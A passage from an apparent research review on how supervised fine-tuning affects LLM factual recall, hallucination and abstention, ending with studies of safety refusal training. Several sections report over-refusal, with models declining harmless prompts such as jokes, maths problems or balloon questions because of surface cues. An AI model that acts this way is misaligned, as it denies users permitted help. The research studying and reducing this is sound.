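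Suppose the model gives Milan a score of 6 for Italy and 4 for Greece. Training it on the statement that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 3. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 2.1 to 6.1, and the model now outputs Greece as Milan's country. If the new place's name were an identifier with an overlap of 0.2, Greece's score for Milan would rise by only 0.6, and the model would still output Italy.

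With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel out. What grows is their random spread, which depends on

$$S = M \times (\text{average squared overlap})$$

where $M$ is the number of new facts. The larger $S$ is, the more likely the model is to lose an old fact, especially if the right answer had only a small lead. This matches the greater losses on facts that the base model knew less firmly.

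The account predicts the order of the rows in the last table, but it doesn't work as a calculation. With a similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers would give an $S$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, because no overlap exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more harm, but the loss was about 4 points with identifiers and 10.3 with name-like places. The similarity scores may overstate the overlap that matters for recalling a country. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and it relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold for their data, such as every new fact having a different answer.

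### Protecting known facts during training

If developers don't need the model to learn new facts from SFT, they can train only some of its weights. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which seem to store much of its factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained only one kind of layer at a time.

If developers do want to add facts, they can use self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one epoch and saved a copy. They then trained on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

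$$L = L_{\text{next-token}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

The extra term grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but it has to change its other predictions as little as possible.

The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
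|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard SFT without unknown facts | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protected known facts because it prevented the model from learning new ones. For the two larger models, the researchers had to restrict training further, to a single part of the attention layers. With self-distillation, the model learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on known facts fell only about two points from its 93% peak. Self-distillation also worked on the larger models, which scored two to three points lower than when trained on known facts alone.

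Penalizing changes to the weights helped much less. The benefit came from preserving the model's preferences among likely answers. Applying the extra term to only the copy's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

Self-distillation keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, including that version's false answers. It can prevent new hallucinations, but it has no way to remove old ones because it still doesn't mark any answer as bad.

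Kaplan and colleagues also tested the remedies on Alpaca, where facts are scattered through ordinary instructions. Standard SFT had lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, but accuracy ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The grading model chose the self-distilled model's answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard SFT and 47.2% for attention-only training, so attention-only training may have made answers somewhat worse.

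These differences are uncertain. The factual test had only 229 questions, so the drop after standard SFT amounts to about six questions. Standard SFT also reached 86.9% after its third epoch, higher than either remedy's final score, before falling in the last two. Stopping after the third epoch would have protected known facts at least as well as the remedies did, which supports Gekhman's advice. But developers usually choose when to stop by the quality of the answers, which here was best at the fourth epoch, when accuracy on known facts had already dropped to 80.3%.

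### Interference or guessing?

The experiment with identifiers is the best evidence on why the model lost facts. In both conditions, the model learned to name a country for places it knew nothing about. If that had taught it to ignore its knowledge in general, training on identifiers should have done as much harm as training on name-like places, but it did less.

The experiment doesn't rule out that a model learns a narrower habit of guessing only when a name looks like a random identifier. This habit would spread to real cities in proportion to how similar their names look, so the graded losses would fit learned guessing too. The experiment also used only one type of question, so it can't explain why the harm in Gekhman's study spread from questions about where places are to questions about who founded companies. Interference might reach that far if the names overlap enough, but nobody has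 tested this.

Interference may depend on more than names. Dang and colleagues rewrote their training tasks and found that losses depended on the wording. Performance on known facts fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording, even when the meaning was different, and by 6 or 7 points on tasks with different wording. Kaplan's identifiers did little harm even though they appeared in exactly the same question as the real places, so shared wording alone isn't enough to cause interference. The two results are compatible if names and wording both affect how similarly the model represents two prompts.

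Gekhman and colleagues changed the answers to "I don't know", but this can't show which explanation is right. The change removes both the new facts and the demonstrations of guessing, so the late damage should disappear under either explanation.

The larger problem is that these experiments measure lost knowledge. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that LLaMA-7B was least accurate after fine-tuning on unknown facts, and treats this as confirmation of Schulman's claim. But interference with what the model already knew would also lower accuracy. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) reports a different problem, that a fine-tuned Llama 2 is unreliable about the new material itself.

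Kaplan and colleagues have good evidence that interference causes much of the loss of known facts, but their results don't show whether SFT makes a model guess more often on questions it could never answer. The base model's answer for Benedict was Louisiana or Texas, and a fine-tuned model that answers Ohio is no less accurate. Accuracy also wouldn't change if SFT had replaced an "I don't know" with a false answer. To test this, researchers would have to let the model abstain and compare how often it answers unknown questions after training on name-like places and after training on identifiers.

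## Can the demonstrations be changed so that the model stops guessing?

Changing the demonstrations can largely stop the model from guessing. If developers first test what a base model knows and then write demonstrations to match, SFT with the ordinary loss can make the model abstain on many questions it would otherwise get wrong. However, the model also leaves out some correct information and declines some questions it could have answered.

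### The model's own answers as demonstrations

More accurate demonstrations can produce a less accurate model. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model write biographies of 500 people in two ways, once from memory and once with retrieved passages in the prompt. They ran SFT on each set and tested the models on 183 other people:

| Model | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | Share correct |
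|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Base model, with retrieved passages | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| After SFT on biographies from memory | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| After SFT on biographies with retrieved passages | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |

The retrieved passages probably contained facts the model hadn't learned, so the better biographies trained it to state things it had no basis for. But the difference is only about two points, and neither set made the model more accurate than it was before SFT.

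FLAME therefore uses the base model's own answers as demonstrations for prompts that call for facts. Lin and colleagues started with 3,200 prompts and human answers, and used a fine-tuned model to identify which prompts called for facts. They kept the human answers to the other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual prompt, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, they gave the base model five similar prompts with human answers as examples, then replaced the original human answer with ten that the model wrote.

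They tested this on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ordinary SFT on the human answers nearly doubled the number of false facts per biography, from 13.5 to 26.8, while correct facts rose from 15.3 to 21.1. This is one of the few direct comparisons with a base model, but the base model had five example biographies in its prompt, which may have kept its answers short. After SFT with FLAME, the model wrote 19.5 false facts and 19.9 correct ones. A grading model rated its answers above those of the ordinary SFT model 51.2% of the time, so they seem to have been no less helpful. But on another set of 141 knowledge-heavy prompts, the share of correct facts was almost the same with FLAME (54.2%) as after ordinary SFT (54.4%).

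Becker and colleagues found no benefit when they applied FLAME to Qwen 3 4B. Evidence supported 34.0% of the claims in the model's biographies, compared with 36.0% after ordinary SFT on the same prompts. This is probably because a base model guesses when asked about something obscure, and FLAME turns the guess into a demonstration. The demonstrations no longer contain facts that only the human demonstrator knew, but they still train the model to answer when it lacks the facts. Lin and colleagues may have got better results because their 70-billion-parameter model had fewer gaps to fill with guesses.

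Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues introduce, is meant to remove those guesses. The base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it. GPT-4o-mini splits the result into claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported claims. This raised the share of supported claims to 42.3%.

### Removing or flagging uncertain claims

Developers can also keep the human answers but cut the parts where the model's uncertainty is highest. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a demonstration in LIMA that cites a 2009 paper on how glial cells migrate in the brain, which is probably too obscure for the model to have learned in pre-training.

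They had GPT-4o split each answer into claims. They scored each claim by its claim-conditioned probability, which uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how uncertain it is about the claim. GPT-4o then rewrote the answers without the most uncertain quarter of the claims.

They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using LFRQA, a set of long human answers with many specialist details. With the original answers, increasing the amount of LFRQA data from 10% to 100% lowered the share of true claims in the model's biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. With the uncertain claims removed, more data made the model more accurate. All models trained for only three epochs, so the drop in accuracy didn't depend on the long training that Gekhman and colleagues used.

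Removing the uncertain claims also made the answers less helpful, according to a grading model prompted to ignore whether they were true. Adding LIMA to the training set made answers more helpful but less accurate. The specialist details that make a demonstration useful are often outside the model's knowledge.

Wu and colleagues therefore propose a method called UNIT, which leaves the answer unchanged and adds a list of its uncertain claims at the end. With enough suitable training data, the models learned to predict their own uncertainty scores moderately well. Their balanced accuracy was between 59% and 72%, where chance is 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of uncertain claims they flagged and the share of certain claims they left alone.

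But the models were barely better than chance at flagging false claims, with balanced accuracies of 50% to 55%. Even with perfect knowledge of its scores and the best possible cut-off, a model would have reached only about 62%. The score only weakly predicts whether a claim is true, because a model can be confident in a false claim.

### Asking the base model about every claim

Recall Rewrite, the other method from Becker and colleagues, replaces the uncertainty score with a direct test of what the model can recall. It processes each demonstration as follows:

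1. GPT-5-mini splits the human answer into claims and marks those that require stored knowledge. Opinions and claims that follow from the prompt need no testing.
2. GPT-5-mini writes five different questions about each marked claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice, which gives ten answers per claim.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
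5. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5-mini rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

Step 5 requires support from two questions because one badly written question might give the answer away. It allows some contradictions because a vague question can have several right answers.

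In one demonstration, the human answer correctly gives dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite removed the 85% figure. In another, the base model attributed lyrics from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence" to U2's "Beautiful Day" all ten times, so Recall Rewrite replaced the human answer with an abstention.

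Recall Rewrite compares the model's answers with the human one, so it caught these errors, which a test of consistency alone would miss. Recall Rewrite would still keep a false claim that appeared in both the human answer and the model's answers.

By this test, 79% of the marked claims were within Qwen 3 4B's knowledge, and 302 of the 3,467 demonstrations became abstentions. The calls to GPT-5-mini cost about $44. At the same rate, processing the 2.15 million prompts in the Olmo 3 SFT set would cost about $27,000, and developers would have to repeat most of the work for each new base model.

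### More accurate biographies, or fewer of them?

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and had it write 500 biographies. Their version of Wu's method drops the uncertain claims without listing them. The counts of unsupported claims below are estimates from the published totals and percentages.

| Training data | Abstentions | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
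|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Uncertain claims dropped | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims but also about half of the supported ones. Dropping uncertain claims removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Which result is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. If a supported claim adds one point and an unsupported claim subtracts one, only the Recall Rewrite model scores above zero.

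Recall Rewrite's FActScore of 76.4, compared with 34.1 for ordinary SFT, overstates the improvement because 50.4 of the 76.4 points are credit for its 252 abstentions. The 248 biographies it wrote average 52.4, compared with 33.6 for ordinary SFT without the credit for abstaining.

Some of the remaining improvement comes from which people the model wrote about. Becker and colleagues compared the two models on the 248 people they both covered. On average, the ordinary SFT model made 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims about each person, and the Recall Rewrite model made 10.3 and 8.0. So 48.5% of the ordinary model's claims about these people were true, compared with 36.0% of its claims overall. Of the 20-point increase in the supported share, then, about 12 points come from leaving out harder people and about 8 from writing more accurately about the others.

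The model was usually right to leave these people out. The ordinary SFT model wrote about 248 of the 252, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in the Eurovision Song Contest. It was mostly right about only one of the 252, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

On WildHalu, the set with more varied subjects, Recall Rewrite abstained 55 times. In eight of those cases, at least 70% of the ordinary model's claims were true. For example, all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, were correct.

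The method also worked on Olmo 3 7B, though the effect was smaller. The share of supported claims in biographies rose from 37.3% to 47.3%, and the model abstained 120 times.

### How unknown claims undo the abstention training

The Recall Rewrite data differ from the original data in two ways, since they contain fewer unknown claims and more abstentions. To see whether the unknown claims mattered, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 abstentions and 1,777 ordinary answers each. They changed only which of the claims requiring stored knowledge they kept in those answers:

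| Known share of those claims | Abstentions on biographies | Abstentions on WildHalu | Biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 45 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 22 | 39.1% |

When half the claims in its training set were unknown, the model almost stopped abstaining on biographies. All three training sets contained the same examples of abstention, which made up about 15% of each, so the model was not simply copying the abstention rate in its training set. Wee and Baghdadi's result was unclear because it left that explanation open.

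The imitation argument predicts this pattern if the model can tell which facts it knows. In the first set, the demonstrated response is always to abstain when a question goes beyond the model's knowledge. In the second set, the demonstrated response is to abstain in only 302 of 2,079 such cases, or about 15%. The other 1,777 answers contain facts the model doesn't know, so it lowers its loss by usually guessing.

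This is better evidence of learned guessing than the experiments that measured lost knowledge. If new facts only disturbed the model's memory of old ones, that wouldn't obviously make it start writing about 200 people it had previously declined to write about. Interference could still contribute if it also damaged the model's ability to recognise unfamiliar names. Becker and colleagues tested only one small model, and the answers differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 13.8 in the second.

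The number of abstention examples also matters. When the researchers kept the usual Recall Rewrite filter but cut the abstentions in the training set from 302 to 100, the model abstained on 66 people, down from 252, and the share of claims that were supported fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That is slightly below the 45.1% from dropping uncertain claims, a much simpler method that kept far more supported claims. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage therefore seems to come from its abstentions, and the careful filtering of claims allows the model to learn from them.

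### Teaching "I don't know" directly

If much of the reduction in guessing comes from demonstrations that abstain, developers might concentrate on those. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions follow the target answers for unfamiliar training examples. If the demonstrations about unfamiliar composers all name a city, the model will name a city for other unfamiliar composers, but if they say "I don't know", it will tend to say that. Developers can therefore leave the demonstrations about familiar facts as they are and change only the others.

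Researchers first have to decide which questions count as unfamiliar to the model. Cheng and colleagues (2024) built their "Idk" (I don't know) datasets from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They replaced the answer with a fixed "I don't know" template wherever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, so the dataset depends on the threshold chosen.

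Their default threshold is 1.0, the strictest possible. A strict threshold leaves fewer demonstrations of guessing, but it also teaches the model to abstain on questions it often gets right. Nearly a quarter of Gekhman's questions were "maybe known", meaning the model often got them right.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) keeps those answers. It asked the base model each training question once and compared the model's answer with the correct one. It then trained the model on the correct answer in every case, followed by "I am sure" if the base model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The trained model answers first and then states whether it is sure, so the developer can treat an unsure answer as an abstention. The method still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know, but also to mark them as unsure.

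A second version needs no correct answers. Zhang and colleagues asked the base model each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied, using their entropy:

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

Here $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the fraction of the ten answers to question $q$ that were $a_j$. If all ten agree, $u$ is zero. If they split evenly between two answers, $u$ is about 0.69. The half of the questions with the highest $u$ got the "unsure" label.

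This version did as well as the original or better in most tests, which makes it useful for questions that nobody has answered yet. But it measures only consistency, so a model that answered "Beautiful Day" ten times out of ten would have an entropy of zero and would learn to say it was sure, whether or not the answer was correct.

### Does abstention transfer to new subjects?

Zhang and colleagues left half the subject areas of two datasets out of training to test whether the models could judge their own answers in new areas. ParaRel tests factual recall, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions. The scores below are average precision, which is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

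| Model | ParaRel: ordinary SFT | ParaRel: R-Tuning | MMLU: ordinary SFT | MMLU: R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons, but the gain was large only for the biggest model, which has 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe abstention as a skill that carries over between tasks. These results support this claim for the biggest model but are mixed for the other two.

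R-Tuning's results on unanswerable questions look much stronger. On three sets of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no known answer, R-Tuning models declined to answer 87% to 99% of the time. Models trained with ordinary SFT declined 1% to 35% of the time, even when the prompt allowed them to. But these sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%.

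The same test suggests that ordinary SFT can make a model either more or less willing to guess. It made the 3-billion and 13-billion-parameter models decline less often on all three sets. On false premises, for example, the 13-billion-parameter model's rate of declining fell from 24% to 6%. The 7-billion-parameter model declined more often on all three sets.

Becker and colleagues' test, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, shows how much of the extra declining is misplaced. Their published precision and recall imply these rates for Qwen 3 4B:

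| Unanswerable questions contain | Unanswerable declined: ordinary SFT | Unanswerable declined: Recall Rewrite | Answerable declined: ordinary SFT | Answerable declined: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false premise | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| An invented concept | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.5% |
| A noun replaced by an invented one | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.1% | 47.3% |

Recall Rewrite made the model decline more questions of every kind. It added more wrong abstentions than right ones on false premises, but more right than wrong on invented concepts. The result for replaced nouns is harder to interpret, because a small model may not know the answer to a question that has one. Declining is then correct, but the test counts it as a mistake.

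Other false abstentions are plainly mistakes that come from the training data. GPT-5-mini replaced some answers with an abstention even though they needed little or no factual knowledge, including the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" In seven cases it had removed no claims. One of these was a logic puzzle that asked whether the user had eaten any pizza, given that all pizzas are food and the user had eaten no food today.

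The model learned from these bad examples as readily as from the good ones. It declined 30 of the 541 prompts on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and most of them asked for jokes, poems or other creative writing. These refusals account for the whole drop in its IFEval score, from 57.5% to 54.3%. Its average over four general tests was only 0.9 points lower than after ordinary SFT. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing an abstention when no claim was removed, which would catch the worst cases.

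### Putting the measurement into the loss

All the methods so far keep the next-token loss. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) changes it, using information about doubtful claims. The paper splits answers written by the language model DeepSeek-V3 into factual claims and gives each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less well-supported sentences. If a sentence relies on an earlier one with a higher score, it takes on that score.

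At each token that states a fact, PRISM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda \times \text{risk} \times \bigl(-\log(1 - p_d)\bigr)$$

Here $p_d$ is the probability of the demonstrated token, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages doubtful claims, and it grows as the model becomes more confident in a risky token.

The penalty lowers the demonstrated token's score and raises all others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the demonstration says a composer was born in Vienna, and the model gives Vienna 60%, Prague 30% and all other answers a combined 10%. Three-quarters of the probability Vienna loses goes to Prague, which may be just as wrong, and very little goes to "I don't know".

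Xu and colleagues avoid teaching the model to prefer Prague by applying the penalty only if Vienna would remain the top choice after its probability was multiplied by one minus the risk. With a risk of 0.1, Vienna would fall to 54% and Prague would rise to 34.5%, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.5, Prague would overtake Vienna, so there is no penalty. A claim with the maximum risk of 1 is never penalized. PRISM therefore reduces overconfidence in moderately doubtful claims but does little to teach abstention. Xu and colleagues report that it produced better factual scores than ordinary SFT and kept general ability competitive. They got the best results with a weak penalty.

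Two related methods from 2025 are NOVA, which filters out training examples that are unfamiliar to the model, and SEAL, which lets the model reject a demonstration that doesn't fit its existing knowledge.

### Can SFT teach a model when to abstain?

Schulman thought that SFT could teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to express it, and Goldberg argued that truthful answers require RL. The results from R-Tuning and Recall Rewrite count against both claims. Both methods trained models with the ordinary loss alone, and when writing biographies, the Recall Rewrite model abstained mostly on people the ordinary SFT model got wrong.

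But the same methods support Goldberg's premise that demonstrators don't know what the model knows. Recall Rewrite and R-Tuning solve this problem by testing the base model first. The model answers questions, a person's answer or another model provides the standard for grading its answers, and the grades determine what each demonstration should say. This resembles RL, except that the grading happens once, before training, and affects the model only through the text it imitates.

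Grades assigned only once go out of date as training changes what the model knows. Self-distillation, which keeps the model close to its earlier predictions, might limit this, but Becker and colleagues didn't combine it with one-time grading.

Developers also have to decide in advance how many correct answers they are willing to lose to avoid a false one. The next-token loss has no term for this tradeoff, so they can set it only indirectly, through the threshold for counting a fact as known and the number of abstentions in the data. To change it, they have to rebuild the dataset and train again, whereas in RL they could change the reward for abstaining.

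## Do demonstrations of refusal stop a model from giving harmful answers?

Demonstrations of refusal work well against direct harmful requests. SFT on a few hundred demonstrations can take a model from complying with most such requests to complying with a few percent. The main drawback is over-refusal, in which safety-tuned models also decline harmless requests that look dangerous. In some experiments, they declined more than half of these. The rate depends heavily on the wording of the refusals and on the harmless demonstrations included with them.

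### Mixing refusals with ordinary answers

Safety SFT keeps the ordinary next-token loss. The developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals, adds harmless prompts with helpful answers, and trains the model on both. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined loss as

$$L = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x, \text{answer})$$

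where $\ell$ is the loss on one demonstration and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$ every demonstration has the same weight, so the balance depends on how many there are of each kind. At $\alpha = 1$ the model trains on refusals alone, and nothing in the loss discourages it from refusing everything.

One set of refusals can be used to train many models, because a developer can usually recognise a harmful request by reading it. Abstentions are harder to reuse because they have to match what each model knows. *Refuse without Refusal* fine-tunes four newer base models on refusals that other researchers had prepared for LLaMA in 2023.

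### How many refusals does a model need?

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a model needs few demonstrations of refusal to answer more safely. They first ran SFT on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with 20,000 Alpaca examples and no added refusals. The resulting model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions, which included a request for a list of ways to make money while breaking the law.

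They then took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and used GPT-3.5 to turn them into instructions and write safe responses, most of them refusals. The researchers added between 100 and 2,000 of these safety examples to the Alpaca examples and had a grading model score the harmfulness of the trained models' answers from 0 to 4. Scores began to fall with only 100, and 500 to 1,000 (about 2% to 5% of the training set) reduced them substantially. Safety prompts make up a similar share, about 5%, of the Olmo 3 SFT set, which was built two years later.

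Adding safety examples hardly changed the model's scores on general tests. With 2,000 safety examples, it scored 77.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, compared with 77.2% without them. But those tests don't include harmless prompts that look harmful. When tested on 50 such prompts from an early version of XSTest, including one about where to shoot a photo, the model with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half. Over-refusal increased with the number of safety examples.

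The form of the training prompts also mattered. Models trained on refusals of questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on refusals of instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The model with no added refusals gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but wrote arguments for such claims when told to. Training on refusals therefore taught the model to reject harmful instructions, using a judgement it could already produce when asked a question.

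*Discern Truth from Falsehood* repeats the recipe on newer models and reports refusal rates, which are easier to compare across studies than an average harmfulness score. After SFT on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refused over 90% of harmful prompts, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 refused 75%. The refusal rate for safe prompts that look harmful rose above 20%. Both rates rose together during training, so stopping earlier would reduce over-refusal but also leave more harmful requests answered.

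### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

A model can get a low training loss by associating refusal with words that are common in harmful prompts, without learning what makes those prompts harmful. Suppose that, in a set of 21,000 demonstrations, the word "kill" appears in 50 harmful prompts and one harmless one. A model that went only by the word would give refusal a probability of 50/51 on all 51 prompts. Its total loss on the decision whether to refuse them would be about 5 nats, so learning to distinguish killing a person from killing weeds would barely reduce the loss over the whole training set.

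If the developer adds 50 more harmless prompts containing "kill", the word stops predicting refusal, and relying on it raises the loss by about 70 nats. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training set had too few examples like these.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured how similar harmful prompts and harmful-looking safe prompts were to the model during safety SFT, using the similarity factor from Ren and Sutherland's learning-dynamics formula. The similarity stayed high and roughly constant, so ordinary training didn't teach the model to separate the two kinds of prompt. Even for an unrelated question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal temporarily reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training.

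To remedy this, the paper adds a stage before SFT that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt, and it reports less over-refusal afterwards. However, the added stage trains on 250 safe prompts from XSTest, which is also one of the paper's five tests of over-refusal, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence of how the model handles new prompts.

### Refusals alone, and refusals with matched harmless requests

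Xue and colleagues study the harmless content in harmful prompts. A request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, for instance, also involves opening a cabinet and retrieving documents. They call this harmless content "refusal triggers" because SFT teaches the model to associate it, like the rest of the prompt, with refusal.

To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts as harmless ones, keeping as much of the original as possible. They also made looser rewrites that dropped some of the details. They then ran safety SFT on a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that others had modified to refuse very little, and measured how often it declined the harmless prompts:

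| Harmless prompt | Before safety SFT | Refusals and ordinary answers ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Loosest rewrite of that prompt | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

After training on refusals alone, the model declined nearly all of these harmless prompts. Adding ordinary answers to the training data reduced these refusals, but the model still declined most of the rewrites closest to the training prompts. It declined fewer as the wording became less similar, as we'd expect if it was responding to surface cues.

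The researchers then used the harmless rewrites as demonstrations, paired with helpful answers. The next table compares the results with those from a mixture that used Alpaca for the harmless part.

| Llama 3 8B, modified to refuse little | Before safety SFT | With about 22,000 Alpaca examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
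| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary chat prompts declined (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems declined (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Difficult harmless prompts declined (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than the 22,000 general ones, but the model gave a few more harmful answers. With looser rewrites as demonstrations, the model declined more chat prompts (60% with the loosest) and answered fewer harmful requests (4% on Sorry-Bench). A modified Qwen 2.5 showed the same pattern. With matched examples instead of Alpaca, it declined 15% of the chat prompts, down from 43%, and answered 3.6% of the HEx-PHI requests, up from 0.3%.

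Xue and colleagues' Llama model declined more prompts after safety SFT than before it on all five of their harmless test sets, which contradicts their claim that their method brings over-refusal below its original level. They also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so any response to a harmful prompt without such a phrase counted as a successful attack, even if it was useless.

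The Alpaca result is also suspiciously bad. In *Refuse without Refusal*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still solved 57% of GSM8K problems after SFT on a mixture of Alpaca and refusals, so it can't have declined almost all of them. Something in Xue's setup, perhaps the weight on refusals, probably made general demonstrations look worse than they are. Matched examples are plausibly better, but how much better is uncertain.

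### Removing "I'm sorry"

*Refuse without Refusal* changes the refusals themselves. Most of the refusals that Bianchi and colleagues collected start with a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and go on to give reasons. The paper's experiments removed one part or the other, then ran SFT on four base models with 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 refusals. The harmful prompts in this table come from MaliciousInstruct and the safe ones from XSTest:

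| Base model | Harmful answered: stock sentence and reasons | Harmful answered: reasons only | Safe declined: stock sentence and reasons | Safe declined: reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 6% | 61% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 6% | 51% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 3% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 3% | 63% | 35% |

The grading model counted any answer that dodged a safe prompt as a refusal, even if it didn't explicitly decline. By this standard, removing the stock sentence roughly halved over-refusal. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained with the stock sentence apologised, while the one trained on reasons alone gave instructions. The second model still refused to help blow up a house, on the grounds that doing so was illegal and dangerous.

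Three of the four models answered more harmful requests without the stock sentence, although Qwen's rate rose by only one point. The increases may partly reflect the grader. With GPT-5.1 as the grader, none of the models trained on reasons alone answered more than 2% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts.

The reasons were longer than the stock sentence, but length doesn't explain the difference. Models trained on only the first sentence of each reason, which was about as short as the stock sentence, still answered far more safe prompts than models trained on the stock sentence alone.

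Repeated wording in the refusals seems to cause much of the model's refusal of safe prompts. When every reasons-only refusal opened with "Thank you for asking!", the share of safe prompts that Llama declined rose from 29% to 56%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Replacing the stock refusal sentence with 15 different ones lowered the share from 61% to 45%. This is probably because a fixed opening gives every harmful prompt the same first token to predict. The model can then commit to refusing before it has written anything about the request, and a rough cue such as "kill" is enough to trigger a refusal.

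A test of individual words supports this. The researchers blanked out one word of the prompt at a time and measured how much this changed the model's uncertainty about its first token. They then classified the most influential word in each of 79 XSTest prompts by hand. For the Llama model trained with the stock sentence, that word was risky-looking in 48 prompts and meaningful in only seven. For the model trained on reasons alone, it was meaningful in 78.

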